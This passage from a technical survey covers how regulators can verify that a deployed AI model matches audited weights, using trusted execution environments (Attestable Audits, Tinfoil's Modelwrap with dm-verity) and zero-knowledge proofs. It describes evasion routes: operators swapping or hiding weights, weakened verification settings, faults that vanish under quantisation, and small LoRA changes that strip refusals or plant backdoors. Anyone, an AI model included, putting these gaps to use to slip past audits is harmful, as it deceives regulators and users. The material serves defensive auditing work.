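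If the software hashes a checkpoint on a disk that the operator controls and then reads the file again to load the model, the operator could switch the file between the two reads. Tinfoil (2026), in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, raises this objection to relying on signed model files, since a signature check verifies the file only at that moment. Attestable Audits avoids the problem by hashing the copy of the model already inside the TEE, and Modelwrap avoids it by checking each piece of the file as the server reads it.

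### How Attestable Audits works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, assume that the parties do not trust one another. The developer will not show its weights to the auditor. The auditor will show its test code and questions to the regulator but not to the developer, who could use them to cheat. The tests and the finished service both run on somebody else's machines. The procedure has three steps:

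1. **Loading.** A TEE starts from a publicly available image and creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes the public key in an attestation, so the developer and the auditor can confirm that the key belongs to a TEE running the approved image. The developer encrypts the model for this TEE and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
2. **Testing and publishing.** The TEE decrypts the uploads, runs the tests and calculates a single overall result. It hashes the model and the audit material, and publishes the result in a public log with an attestation that links it to the digests. Then the TEE shuts down.
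3. **Answering users.** A new TEE downloads the attestations from the log, and the developer loads the model into it. The TEE hashes the model and stops if the digest is wrong. Otherwise it accepts encrypted prompts from users and attaches an attestation to each answer.

In the third step, the attestation for each answer covers

H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

where M is the model, p the prompt, x the answer and R the audit result. The user checks the hardware's signature, confirms that the measurements belong to the public image, and looks up the digest and the result in the log. A user who receives a harmful answer can show the attestation to a regulator as proof that the audited model produced it.

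The operator cannot put a false digest in the signed answers, as it could in Sharif's proposal, because the program that inserts the digest is part of the measured image. Altering the program would change the measurements, and the user's check would fail.

The TEE also confines the tests and the model to a sandbox, a restricted area within the TEE. Otherwise, malicious code in either could tamper with the program that computes the digests.

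In the paper's text, the TEE signs the result together with the digests, but in the pseudocode it signs only the two digests and publishes the result separately. An implementer who follows the pseudocode exactly might build a system that lets someone change the result before it reaches the log.

The table lists what becomes public and who can see the rest.

| Item | What the public sees | Who else has the item itself |
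|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Digest | Developer |
| Test code and questions | Digest | Auditor and regulator |
| Audit result | The result | Everyone |
| Starting image | The image, its build scripts and its measurements | Everyone |
| Prompt and answer | Nothing, unless the user discloses them | User |

Publishing a digest of the questions prevents the auditor from changing them later and claiming the result came from the new set. The public cannot judge the quality of the questions from the digest, so users have to rely on the regulator for that.

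### Auditing a quantised copy

Schnabl and colleagues add an optional step before the audit for models that are too big for the TEE. The developer loads the full model into a TEE, which quantises it and publishes an attestation containing the digests of both versions. The regulator can then rely on the hardware's signature, rather than the operator's word, as evidence that the quantised model came from the full one.

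The developer may then deploy the full model, although the auditor tested only the quantised one. Schnabl and colleagues consider the audit a valid approximation in that case, but the attestation shows only how the quantised model was made, not that its test results apply to the full model. A developer who knew that the auditor would test the quantised version might try to train a model whose faults disappear when it is quantised. When the hardware allows it, the auditor should test the same weights that users will get.

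### The Llama-3.1 prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to GPUs. They used an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, quantised to 4 bits to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions, XSum contains texts to summarise briefly, and ToxicChat contains messages from users, some of them attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor without a TEE, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

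| | TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, 4 processor cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE itself slowed the model by about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave. The lack of a GPU slowed the model far more. At the speeds in the table, producing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU. Copying the model into the enclave added two minutes at most.

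At the prices in the table, an audit in the TEE costs about 48 times as much as one on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU and leaves out the cost of the TEE.

The TEE had no visible effect on answer quality. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between the first two columns to randomness in text generation. They attribute the larger gap between those columns and the GPU's results to reduced precision and a shorter input limit. An auditor can learn very little from the toxicity rates, since 2.4% and 2.6% of 500 prompts are only 12 and 13 answers. A realistic safety audit would need many more prompts, and at under two tokens a second it would be slow.

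The prototype also lacks some protections that a real service would need, such as a defence against replayed messages. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but noted that TEEs did not yet support several GPUs working together.

### Larger models since 2025

By June 2026, several GPUs could work together in a TEE. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe tests that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, did on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. The model ran in a TEE that included eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Running in such a TEE typically makes a model 5% to 7% slower in ordinary use.

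Pour Demain also attached a tool that records the model's activations, so that an auditor could study what happens inside the model as well as its answers. With the tool running, the protection made the model 33% to 38% slower. A server normally records the hundreds of GPU operations needed for one token and replays them with a single instruction. The tool cannot work during a replay, so the processor has to send each instruction separately, over a link to the GPU that the TEE encrypts. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better-designed tool to avoid some of this delay. Their figures come from the blog of Tinfoil, which sells the service that Pour Demain used, but the slowdown they report is far smaller than the hundredfold one in the 2025 prototype.

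Two later designs also attach a digest of the weights to each answer. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system in which several models plan, carry out and judge a task. The system hashes each model's weights once per run, and each prompt and answer separately, so that an operator cannot replace a model unnoticed. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE also hashes the weights once, at start-up, and uses that digest in every later attestation. Hashing the weights for every answer would take far too long, and the TEE protects the loaded copy after start-up.

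### Modelwrap: from the download to the report

Tinfoil runs AI models for customers inside TEEs and publishes the code it uses to package their weights. Modelwrap links a model on Hugging Face to a hardware report in six steps:

1. **Pinned download.** The user gives the model's name and a commit, an identifier for one exact revision of its files. Modelwrap downloads that revision and compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums.
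2. **Normalised layout.** It arranges the files and folders in a standard way.
3. **Disk image.** It packs them into a single read-only disk image in EROFS, a Linux format for data that does not change.
4. **Merkle root.** It divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a Merkle tree over them with SHA-256. The root is 32 bytes long.
5. **Kernel command line.** The root goes into a configuration file, along with the other software the server will run. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the SHA-256 digest of this file then goes into the kernel command line, a short list of settings that Linux receives as it starts.
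6. **Attestation report.** The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the command line, and signs the result.

In symbols, with r for the root and c for the digest of the configuration file:

r = Merkle root of the disk image

c = H(configuration file containing r)

report = signature on the measurements of the firmware, the kernel and a command line containing c

Changing a single weight changes r, c and the measurements in the report. The signed report therefore commits the server to particular weights before it loads any of them.

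As Linux boots, it checks that the configuration file matches the digest given in the command line. It also checks a separate attestation from each NVIDIA GPU and stops if any attestation fails. The program that runs the model starts only after these checks pass.

### Checking every read

A Linux component called dm-verity enforces the commitment. When the server program reads a block of the disk image, dm-verity hashes the block and follows the Merkle tree up to the root. If the result does not match the committed root hash, the program gets a read error instead of the data, so altered weights never reach the model. The program needs no changes, so Tinfoil can use standard software such as vLLM. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system files since 2013.

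Each node of the tree fills one 4,096-byte block, which has room for 128 digests of 32 bytes. For a 140-gigabyte model, the sizes are as follows:

data: 140 × 10^9 / 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million blocks

tree: 267,029 + 2,087 + 17 + 1 = 269,134 blocks

extra storage: 269,134 × 4,096 bytes ≈ 1.1 gigabytes, or 0.8%

Tinfoil measured the same 0.8% for its models. The operator can store the tree on its own disk beside the weights, because dm-verity would detect changes to either. Only the 32-byte root needs protection. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, nothing further authenticates the root, so it has to come from a trusted source, such as a verified command line.

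The same page lists settings that weaken the protection. One makes the kernel log a bad block but return the data anyway. Another makes the kernel check each block only the first time it is read, which would miss changes to the disk while the server is running. An auditor should confirm from the published code that the measured software uses neither setting.

### Build times and loading times

Tinfoil timed the packaging of three models:

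| Model | Size | Time to build the image and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

This happens once for each version of a model. Checking the data as it is read adds time whenever a server starts. On a fast drive, loading took about 80% longer from a cold cache, with none of the files already in memory. Tinfoil expects to recover some of that time with Linux 6.19, which reads such disks roughly 35% faster.

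Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no further work and the model answers at full speed, so an operator that rarely restarts its servers loses little time. dm-verity is also harder to avoid than an ordinary hash check, which users of the Stable Diffusion web UI could turn off, because removing it would change the measurements.

### Rebuilding the root from public weights

Anyone can download the same revision of a public model, run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root with the one in Tinfoil's configuration file. The roots match only if both runs produce identical bytes, which is also a difficulty with TensorFlow, safetensors and GGUF files. To address this, Tinfoil uses numbered "pack schemas", which its *Model weights* describes as fixed specifications of the file layout and the tools that build the image. If Tinfoil changes the layout, it gives the new schema a new number,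 and auditors can still reproduce old roots with the old schema.

Modelwrap normally runs in a container, a package that includes the exact version of every tool. Users can instead run it with the tools on their own computer, but Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) warns that the output bytes then depend on which versions they have installed. An auditor who did this might get a different root even if the weights were the right ones.

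The encoding is therefore deterministic but not canonical. The root also depends on the model's name and revision, from which Modelwrap derives a value that it adds to the input of every hash in the tree. The same weights under another name will have a different root, so an auditor's register would need to list the root beside the ordinary file digest.

### Connecting the report to the conversation

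An operator could run the audited model on one protected server, send the regulator that server's genuine report, and answer questions from another server. Tinfoil prevents this by having the TEE create its own encryption keys. The public key goes into the report, and the private key never leaves the TEE. Before sending any data, the customer's software confirms that the server is using the key in the report.

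In Tinfoil's main service, customers connect to a router, a program in its own TEE that passes their requests to the model servers. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies each model server before sending it anything. The router repeats this check periodically and stops using a server whose attestation has expired. It also provides a list of the servers it has accepted, with the software release and expected measurement for each model. A regulator who has verified the router can read this list to see which releases are in service.

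### What each system leaves to trust

Neither system removes the need for trust. Both move it away from the operator, to the parties in this table.

| | Attestable Audits prototype | Modelwrap in Tinfoil's service |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware maker | Amazon | AMD or Intel for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPUs |
| Software that loads and checks the weights | Public enclave image that includes llama.cpp | Linux with dm-verity, a server program such as vLLM, and the configuration file |
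| Source of the reference digest | The TEE that ran the audit, through a public log | A revision on Hugging Face or the owner of private weights, through a configuration file in a public repository |
| Link to a test result | Yes | No |

In the prototype, Amazon runs the cloud servers and its hypervisor produces the attestation documents, so the evidence is of little use to a regulator who suspects Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which one to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off but increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the weights and the test questions.

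Researchers have found major vulnerabilities in TEEs, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, so attestation is stronger evidence when the operator is ordinary than when it is determined and has its own data centre. Similarly, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates none of twenty ways of governing models in use as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the quality of the evidence depends on keeping the list of expected measurements up to date. A regulator would have to remove software from its list once somebody finds a flaw in it.

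Auditors must also examine the software, because a measurement identifies a program but does not show what it does. Tinfoil records its expected measurements in Sigstore's public log. According to Tinfoil, the log proves only which program GitHub's machines built, not that the program matches the published source code. Tinfoil therefore makes its Linux image reproducible, so that an auditor can build it from the source and compare the measurements.

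With Modelwrap, the auditor also has to read the configuration file, because a correct root hash in that file doesn't guarantee that the server runs the audited weights unchanged. The file contains the command that starts the server program, including the location of the weights. A dishonest operator could mount the audited weights but direct the program to other weights hidden in its container. The operator could also set the program to quantise the weights as it loads them, after dm-verity has checked every block. The attestation report covers all these settings, so the operator cannot hide them from an auditor who reads the file, but a regulator who compared only the root hash would miss them.

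The reference digest needs the most care. Tinfoil's router accepts a model server if it matches the latest release of that model's configuration, and Tinfoil publishes those releases. If Tinfoil released a configuration with different weights, the router would accept the new servers. The public log would record the change, but nothing would stop it. Tinfoil has a beta feature that lets customers require a particular release. A regulator would need something like it, set to the release that the auditor examined.

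In Attestable Audits the reference digest comes from the audit, so this problem does not arise in the same form. The developer could submit a new model for audit, but the log would record its result under a different digest. A user would still have to check the result, since the TEE will serve a model whatever its score.

### Private weights

Both systems can show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model has not changed. With Modelwrap, the owner builds the disk image from its own copy and publishes only the root. Customers cannot rebuild the image, but they can check whether the root in today's report matches the one they saw last month. The owner can also encrypt the image and release the key only to a TEE whose attestation is correct, so that Tinfoil cannot read the weights either.

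*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* assumes that digests of private values disclose nothing about them. This assumption is reasonable for unpublished weights but may not hold for a private input short enough to guess. A TEE also cannot stop people from learning about a model by querying it, which Schnabl and colleagues list as a remaining gap.

An unchanged root does not show that anybody has tested the weights, so the auditor has to run its tests on the same image inside a TEE and record the root from that TEE's report as the reference digest. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe this as a "verifiable clean room", in which the developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the tests, and each side can confirm which software will run. The regulator could later compare the auditor's root with the one in the public service's report. Only the developer would hold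 the weights outside a TEE, so a developer that kept its weights to itself could still be checked, which was not possible under the data trust that Chan and colleagues proposed.

The comparison would still require trusting the hardware's makers. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by replacing the hardware's signature with a mathematical proof, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower.

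## Matching weights that stay secret: zero-knowledge proofs

Like a TEE, a zero-knowledge proof lets a regulator check weights without seeing them, but it doesn't require trusting a hardware maker. The developer keeps its weights and produces a file showing that weights with a certain hash gave a certain answer. In 2024 this was feasible only for small models. By November 2026 it worked for a model with 400 billion weights, though generating a proof still takes far more computing than generating the answer.

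### How the proofs work

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the statement might be:

"I know weights W such that H(W) = h, and the network with these weights turns the input x into the answer y."

The verifier sees h, x and y, but not W. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. The prover rewrites the network's calculation as a long list of simple equations, called constraints. One might require a certain number to be the product of two others.
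2. It runs the network, records every intermediate value and commits to all of them, much as a Merkle root commits to a file.
3. A random challenge determines which values the prover must reveal, and the verifier checks that they fit the equations.
4. The prover mixes random numbers into what it reveals, so that the verifier learns nothing about W.

A random sample of ordinary file blocks can easily miss one altered block. Proof systems avoid this by encoding the recorded values as polynomials, which spreads any error over almost every point the verifier might check. Two different polynomials of degree D have the same value at no more than D points. If the challenge is drawn at random from q points, a false claim passes with probability at most D/q, so designers make q very large.

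The prover can generate the verifier's challenge itself by hashing its own commitments, since it could not have known the digest before committing. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later. If the proof is short, it is called a zkSNARK, or "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". According to Lean's *ArkLib*, a page on computer-checked proof systems, verifying such a proof takes much less computation than repeating the work.

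### Proving a benchmark result

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses these proofs against two kinds of deception. A provider might invent a benchmark score, or earn the score honestly and then serve a different model. In the paper's example of the second, a vendor fine-tunes a model for safety, publishes the safety results, and serves the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better.

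Their system uses EZKL, an open-source toolkit:

1. The developer converts the model to ONNX, a standard file format, and EZKL turns it into constraints. This produces a large proving key, pk, for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
2. The developer runs the model on the benchmark at normal speed and saves each input x and answer y.
3. For each pair it generates a proof π, which contains the hash of the weights:

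   Prove(pk, W, x, y) → π, containing H(W) and y

4. It publishes the proofs together. Anyone can verify them, confirm that H(W) is the same in all of them, and work out the score.
5. Later, a user or auditor challenges an answer y* that the live service gave to an input x*. The provider must produce a new proof for that pair with the same H(W).

The provider can produce the proof after answering, so users do not have to wait for it. However, a late proof shows only that the provider has weights with the right hash that can produce y*, not that it used them at the time. A provider that used a cheaper model would still pass if the audited model gives the same answer. Such matches are common with one-word answers and unlikely with long ones, so a regulator should challenge long answers.

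The table shows what outsiders learn:

| Item | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|
| Weights | Only the hash H(W) |
| Benchmark questions and correct answers | Everything |
| The model's answers | Everything, unless the developer adds a further proof that reveals only the score |
| Architecture | The general type, such as a transformer |
| Tokenizer | Everything, but the proof does not cover it |

The constraints reveal the network's general architecture because they follow its operations. South and colleagues suggest that later systems could hide some details, such as the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger.

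The proof does not cover the tokenizer, so an operator could tamper with the vocabulary, as in a GGUF file, and still prove that the audited weights produced the answer. The auditor therefore needs a separate digest of the tokenizer.

The benchmark is public, so a developer could train on it and then prove a high but meaningless score. The Attestable Audits prototype avoids this by hiding the questions from the developer.

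EZKL also depends on public random parameters. Anyone who knew the secret numbers used to create them could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute to the parameters in turn, each using their own secret, and the parameters are safe if at least one person destroys theirs. Some newer systems, including the one in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), don't need this setup.

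### A different model and a different hash

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so EZKL converts the weights to fixed-point form, in which each number is a whole multiple of a small step. With a step of 1/1,024, the weight 0.1 becomes 102 steps, or about 0.0996. A coarser step means the proof takes less computation, but the answers may differ from the original model's by a few percent. The developer can measure the converted model's score before generating any proofs. The auditor should also test the converted model, because that is the version the proofs cover.

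EZKL also computes the hash H(W) inside the proof with a method based on polynomials, so the result will not match the SHA-256 digest of the checkpoint file. An auditor who holds the checkpoint can repeat the conversion, compute H(W), and record it beside the file digest.

Proving an ordinary file hash is possible but slow. Solberg (2026) built the constraints for BLAKE3, one of the hash functions that OMS supports, in *Sable*, a proof system for language models. At the fastest rate Solberg measured, 1.3 microseconds per 64-byte step, proving the BLAKE3 digest of a 140-gigabyte checkpoint would take about 50 minutes. The developer would need to do this only once per model.

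### What proofs cost in 2024

South and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to run several small models once each. They used ordinary processors, and their main test machine had 1 terabyte of memory.

| Model | Weights | Constraints | Proving time | Proving key | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for reading digits | 3,600 | 1,900 | 0.3 s | 14 MB | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 36,000 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 0.03 s |
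| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 496,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 0.10 s |
| Generator of face images | 1.1 million | 2.0 million | 142 s | 16 GB | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 2.69 s |

Proving time depends on the number of operations rather than the number of weights. The transformer has a quarter as many weights as the image generator but took almost 20 times as long to prove. Memory was a tighter limit than time, because the machine has to hold the proving key.

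Each proof for a language model covers one token. Proving nanoGPT's answers to a benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions, each answered with one token, would therefore have taken about 16 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. South and colleagues concluded that frontier models were out of reach. EZKL's memory use was still a problem in 2026. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, the most EZKL could handle was parts of a transformer 512 numbers wide, compared with 768 for the smallest GPT-2.

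### Large language models by 2026

Systems designed for language models have greatly reduced the computation needed for a proof. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) targets models the size of GPT-2, and Solberg gives its proving time as about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists 150 seconds per token for the larger Llama-3 8B, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that this result used a single processor core.

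The table uses figures that Solberg reports to compare three systems that run on graphics chips: zkLLM (2024), Sable (2026) and Anthropic's FlashProve (2026).

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
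| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick is a "mixture of experts" and uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which is why it can be so large. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per prompt, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most probable one after the prompt. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser rule.

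Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choices the server makes when picking tokens. At public rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. It is about 135 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. By comparison, Anchuri and colleagues measured zkLLM's proof for a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 at 183 kilobytes.

Sable's proofs reveal some of the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the weights. Solberg therefore intends the current version for auditors of openly available models. Anyone with such a model can recompute the Merkle root that identifies its weights. FlashProve is more relevant for secret weights.

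Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that computes with whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most probable token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and FlashProve's matches its original at 91% to 93%. Even an honest operator therefore could not prove most long answers if it served the original model. It has to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor has to test that version. Any loss of quality may be small. Solberg's whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

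In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Liang Song tries to avoid the substitute model. The server runs normally and commits to its intermediate results, and the provider later proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct to within rounding error. This guarantee is weaker. With the default settings, it applies only when more than half of the calculation is wrong, so it could miss an operator that had fine-tuned only a few layers. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The largest model with a reported full proving time has 0.6 billion weights, and its proof took 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights, but only in a single run.

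Proving every answer is now possible for large language models, but it is not yet practical for a busy service. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the same work in Solberg's own serving program, and about 90 times as long as in a standard 8-bit serving program. An operator would need dozens of GPUs making proofs for each GPU answering users. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, describes even the practical systems of the time as early-stage infrastructure. Secure hardware gives weaker assurance but typically slows a model by only a few percent.

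Proving a random sample of answers is much more affordable. If a service gives a million answers a month and a regulator challenges one in a thousand, the proofs add about 9% to the computing cost of standard 8-bit serving. An operator that used a different model for 1% of its answers would escape all 1,000 challenges with a probability of

(1 − 0.01)^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

assuming that the other model's answers differ from the audited one's. The operator must not know in advance which answers the regulator will choose.

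### Proving that a change is small

In all these systems the weights either match the recorded hash or do not. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes proofs that let a deployer fine-tune an audited model and then show that it changed the model only in permitted ways, without making the original or the new weights public.

Write W₀ for the trusted base model, W* for the fine-tuned one, and

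Δ = W* − W₀

for the difference, which Shang and Chen call the drift. The verifier has a commitment to each set of weights and a policy that sets a limit on Δ for each part of the network. An honest deployer that stays within the policy must always pass, and one that exceeds it must almost never pass. The proof must reveal nothing else about the weights, and its size must depend mainly on the kind of change rather than on the size of the model.

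The policy can use three kinds of limit:

| Limit | What the deployer may do | Proof for one part of the network | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Change every weight, if the total change is small | 20–40 KB | 14 ms |
| Rank | Add a change with a simple pattern | 4–10 KB | 5 ms |
| Sparsity | Change only a few weights, by any amount | 3–5 KB | 9 ms |

The rank limit suits LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method. A table of numbers has rank 1 if each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The sum of r such tables has rank at most r. A rank-8 change to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights can alter all 16.8 million of them, but 65,536 numbers are enough to describe the change.

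A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the row numbers are 1 and 2 and the column numbers are 3 and −1. The change is then

Δ = [3, −1; 6, −2]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The deployer turns the table and the two lists into polynomials:

P(x, y) = 3 − y + 6x − 2xy

f(x) = 1 + 2x and g(y) = 3 − y

If the rank is 1, P(x, y) equals f(x) × g(y) everywhere. After the deployer has committed to P, f and g, the verifier picks a random point, say x = 5 and y = 7. Both sides equal −44, so the change passes. If the deployer had secretly changed the last entry from −2 to −1, P(5, 7) would be −9 and the check would fail. When the verifier chooses from a realistic number of points, a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

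This equation has to hold exactly. If the deployer adds a LoRA update to the weights and rounds the result to 16 bits, the rounding errors will usually raise the rank far above the limit. An honest deployer may therefore have to keep the update in a separate file.

To check the sparsity limit, the deployer first commits to a list of the changes it says it made. The verifier, which never sees the weights, then picks a random number for each weight. The deployer multiplies each weight by its number and adds up the results, once for the old weights and once for the new. It must prove, against its commitments, that the difference between these totals equals the sum of the listed changes, each multiplied by the number for its weight. If the list leaves out a change, the two will almost certainly not match.

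The norm limit uses random sums too. For each one, the deployer gives every entry of Δ a random plus or minus sign, adds them up and proves the total is below a threshold. The deployer must commit to W* before the signs are chosen, or it could design a large change whose sums are all near zero.

Shang and Chen also prove that a policy needs some structure of this kind for the guarantee to hold against cheaters with unlimited computing power. If a policy allows arbitrary changes to a fixed share of the weights, a proof with that guarantee must grow in proportion to the model. This result doesn't apply to ordinary zkSNARKs, because their guarantee is only meant to hold against cheaters with limited computing power.

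### Results and weak points

For a transformer with 7 billion weights, the complete proof took 8.2 minutes to generate on one NVIDIA A100. It was 3.8 megabytes and took about a third of a second to verify. Shang and Chen estimate that a general-purpose zkSNARK for the same comparison would exceed 1 gigabyte. Their published test files contain synthetic weights with the same dimensions as real models. These are enough to measure sizes and times, but they cannot show whether the limits would stop a real attempt to remove a model's safeguards.

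The norm check also looks weaker than the paper reports. Shang and Chen state that it rejects changes more than 10% over the limit ε, with a chance of error δ below 2^−30. But they set the threshold for each random sum at

τ = ε √(2 ln(2m / δ))

where m is the number of sums. With ε = 0.05, their formula for m gives about 8,300 if its unspecified constant is 1, and τ is then about 7.8ε. A change of size 1.1ε typically produces sums of around 1.1ε, so it would nearly always pass. Rejection would reach the stated reliability only at about 2.6ε. A regulator that needed a strict limit would have to set ε well below it.

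Shang and Chen also describe scaling to models with 70 to 500 billion weights as an engineering challenge. Their rank proofs depend on the same kind of secret setup as EZKL. The proof covers only the two sets of committed weights, so the regulator still needs a proof for individual answers or an attestation to know that the server is running W*.

### Whether to allow bounded changes

The main argument for allowing bounded changes is that deployed models change often. A plain digest can't distinguish correcting one fault from retraining the whole model, so a regulator must either repeat the audit after each change or start ignoring mismatches. A proof that takes minutes would let a hospital, for example, adapt an audited model to its own records without showing anyone the result. The policy can also freeze chosen layers. Shang and Chen cite studies suggesting that backdoors and the removal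 of safeguards usually need larger or more complex changes than ordinary fine-tuning, so limits would at least restrict what an attacker could do.

A norm limit could also help with quantisation, which changes nearly every weight slightly. The regulator could verify that the quantised copy is close to the audited original without trusting the operator. But the limit would also allow a deliberate change of the same total size, which can do much more harm than rounding.

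The argument for a new audit is that an audit concerns behaviour, and these proofs limit only the weights. Shang and Chen acknowledge that a small change can have a disproportionate effect. Developers use LoRA because it can teach a model new behaviour with little compute. In a 7-billion-weight model with 32 layers, a rank-8 change to four tables in each layer gives the deployer about 8.4 million numbers to choose, which is plenty to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

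Shang and Chen recommend setting the limits by measuring how much ordinary fine-tuning changes a model and allowing two to three times as much, or twice the usual rank if the fine-tuning method is unknown. Their system also lets deployers chain proofs from one version to the next, but the changes add up. Ten rank-8 updates can produce a change of rank 80, so each version needs a proof against both its predecessor and the audited model.

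The case for retesting after any change to the weights is stronger when the audit covered dangerous capabilities or safeguards. A proof that the change was limited can still help a regulator decide how urgently to retest and what to test. The regulator could immediately suspend a version that exceeds the limits and, for a version within them, set a short deadline for repeating the tests most likely to reveal lost safeguards.
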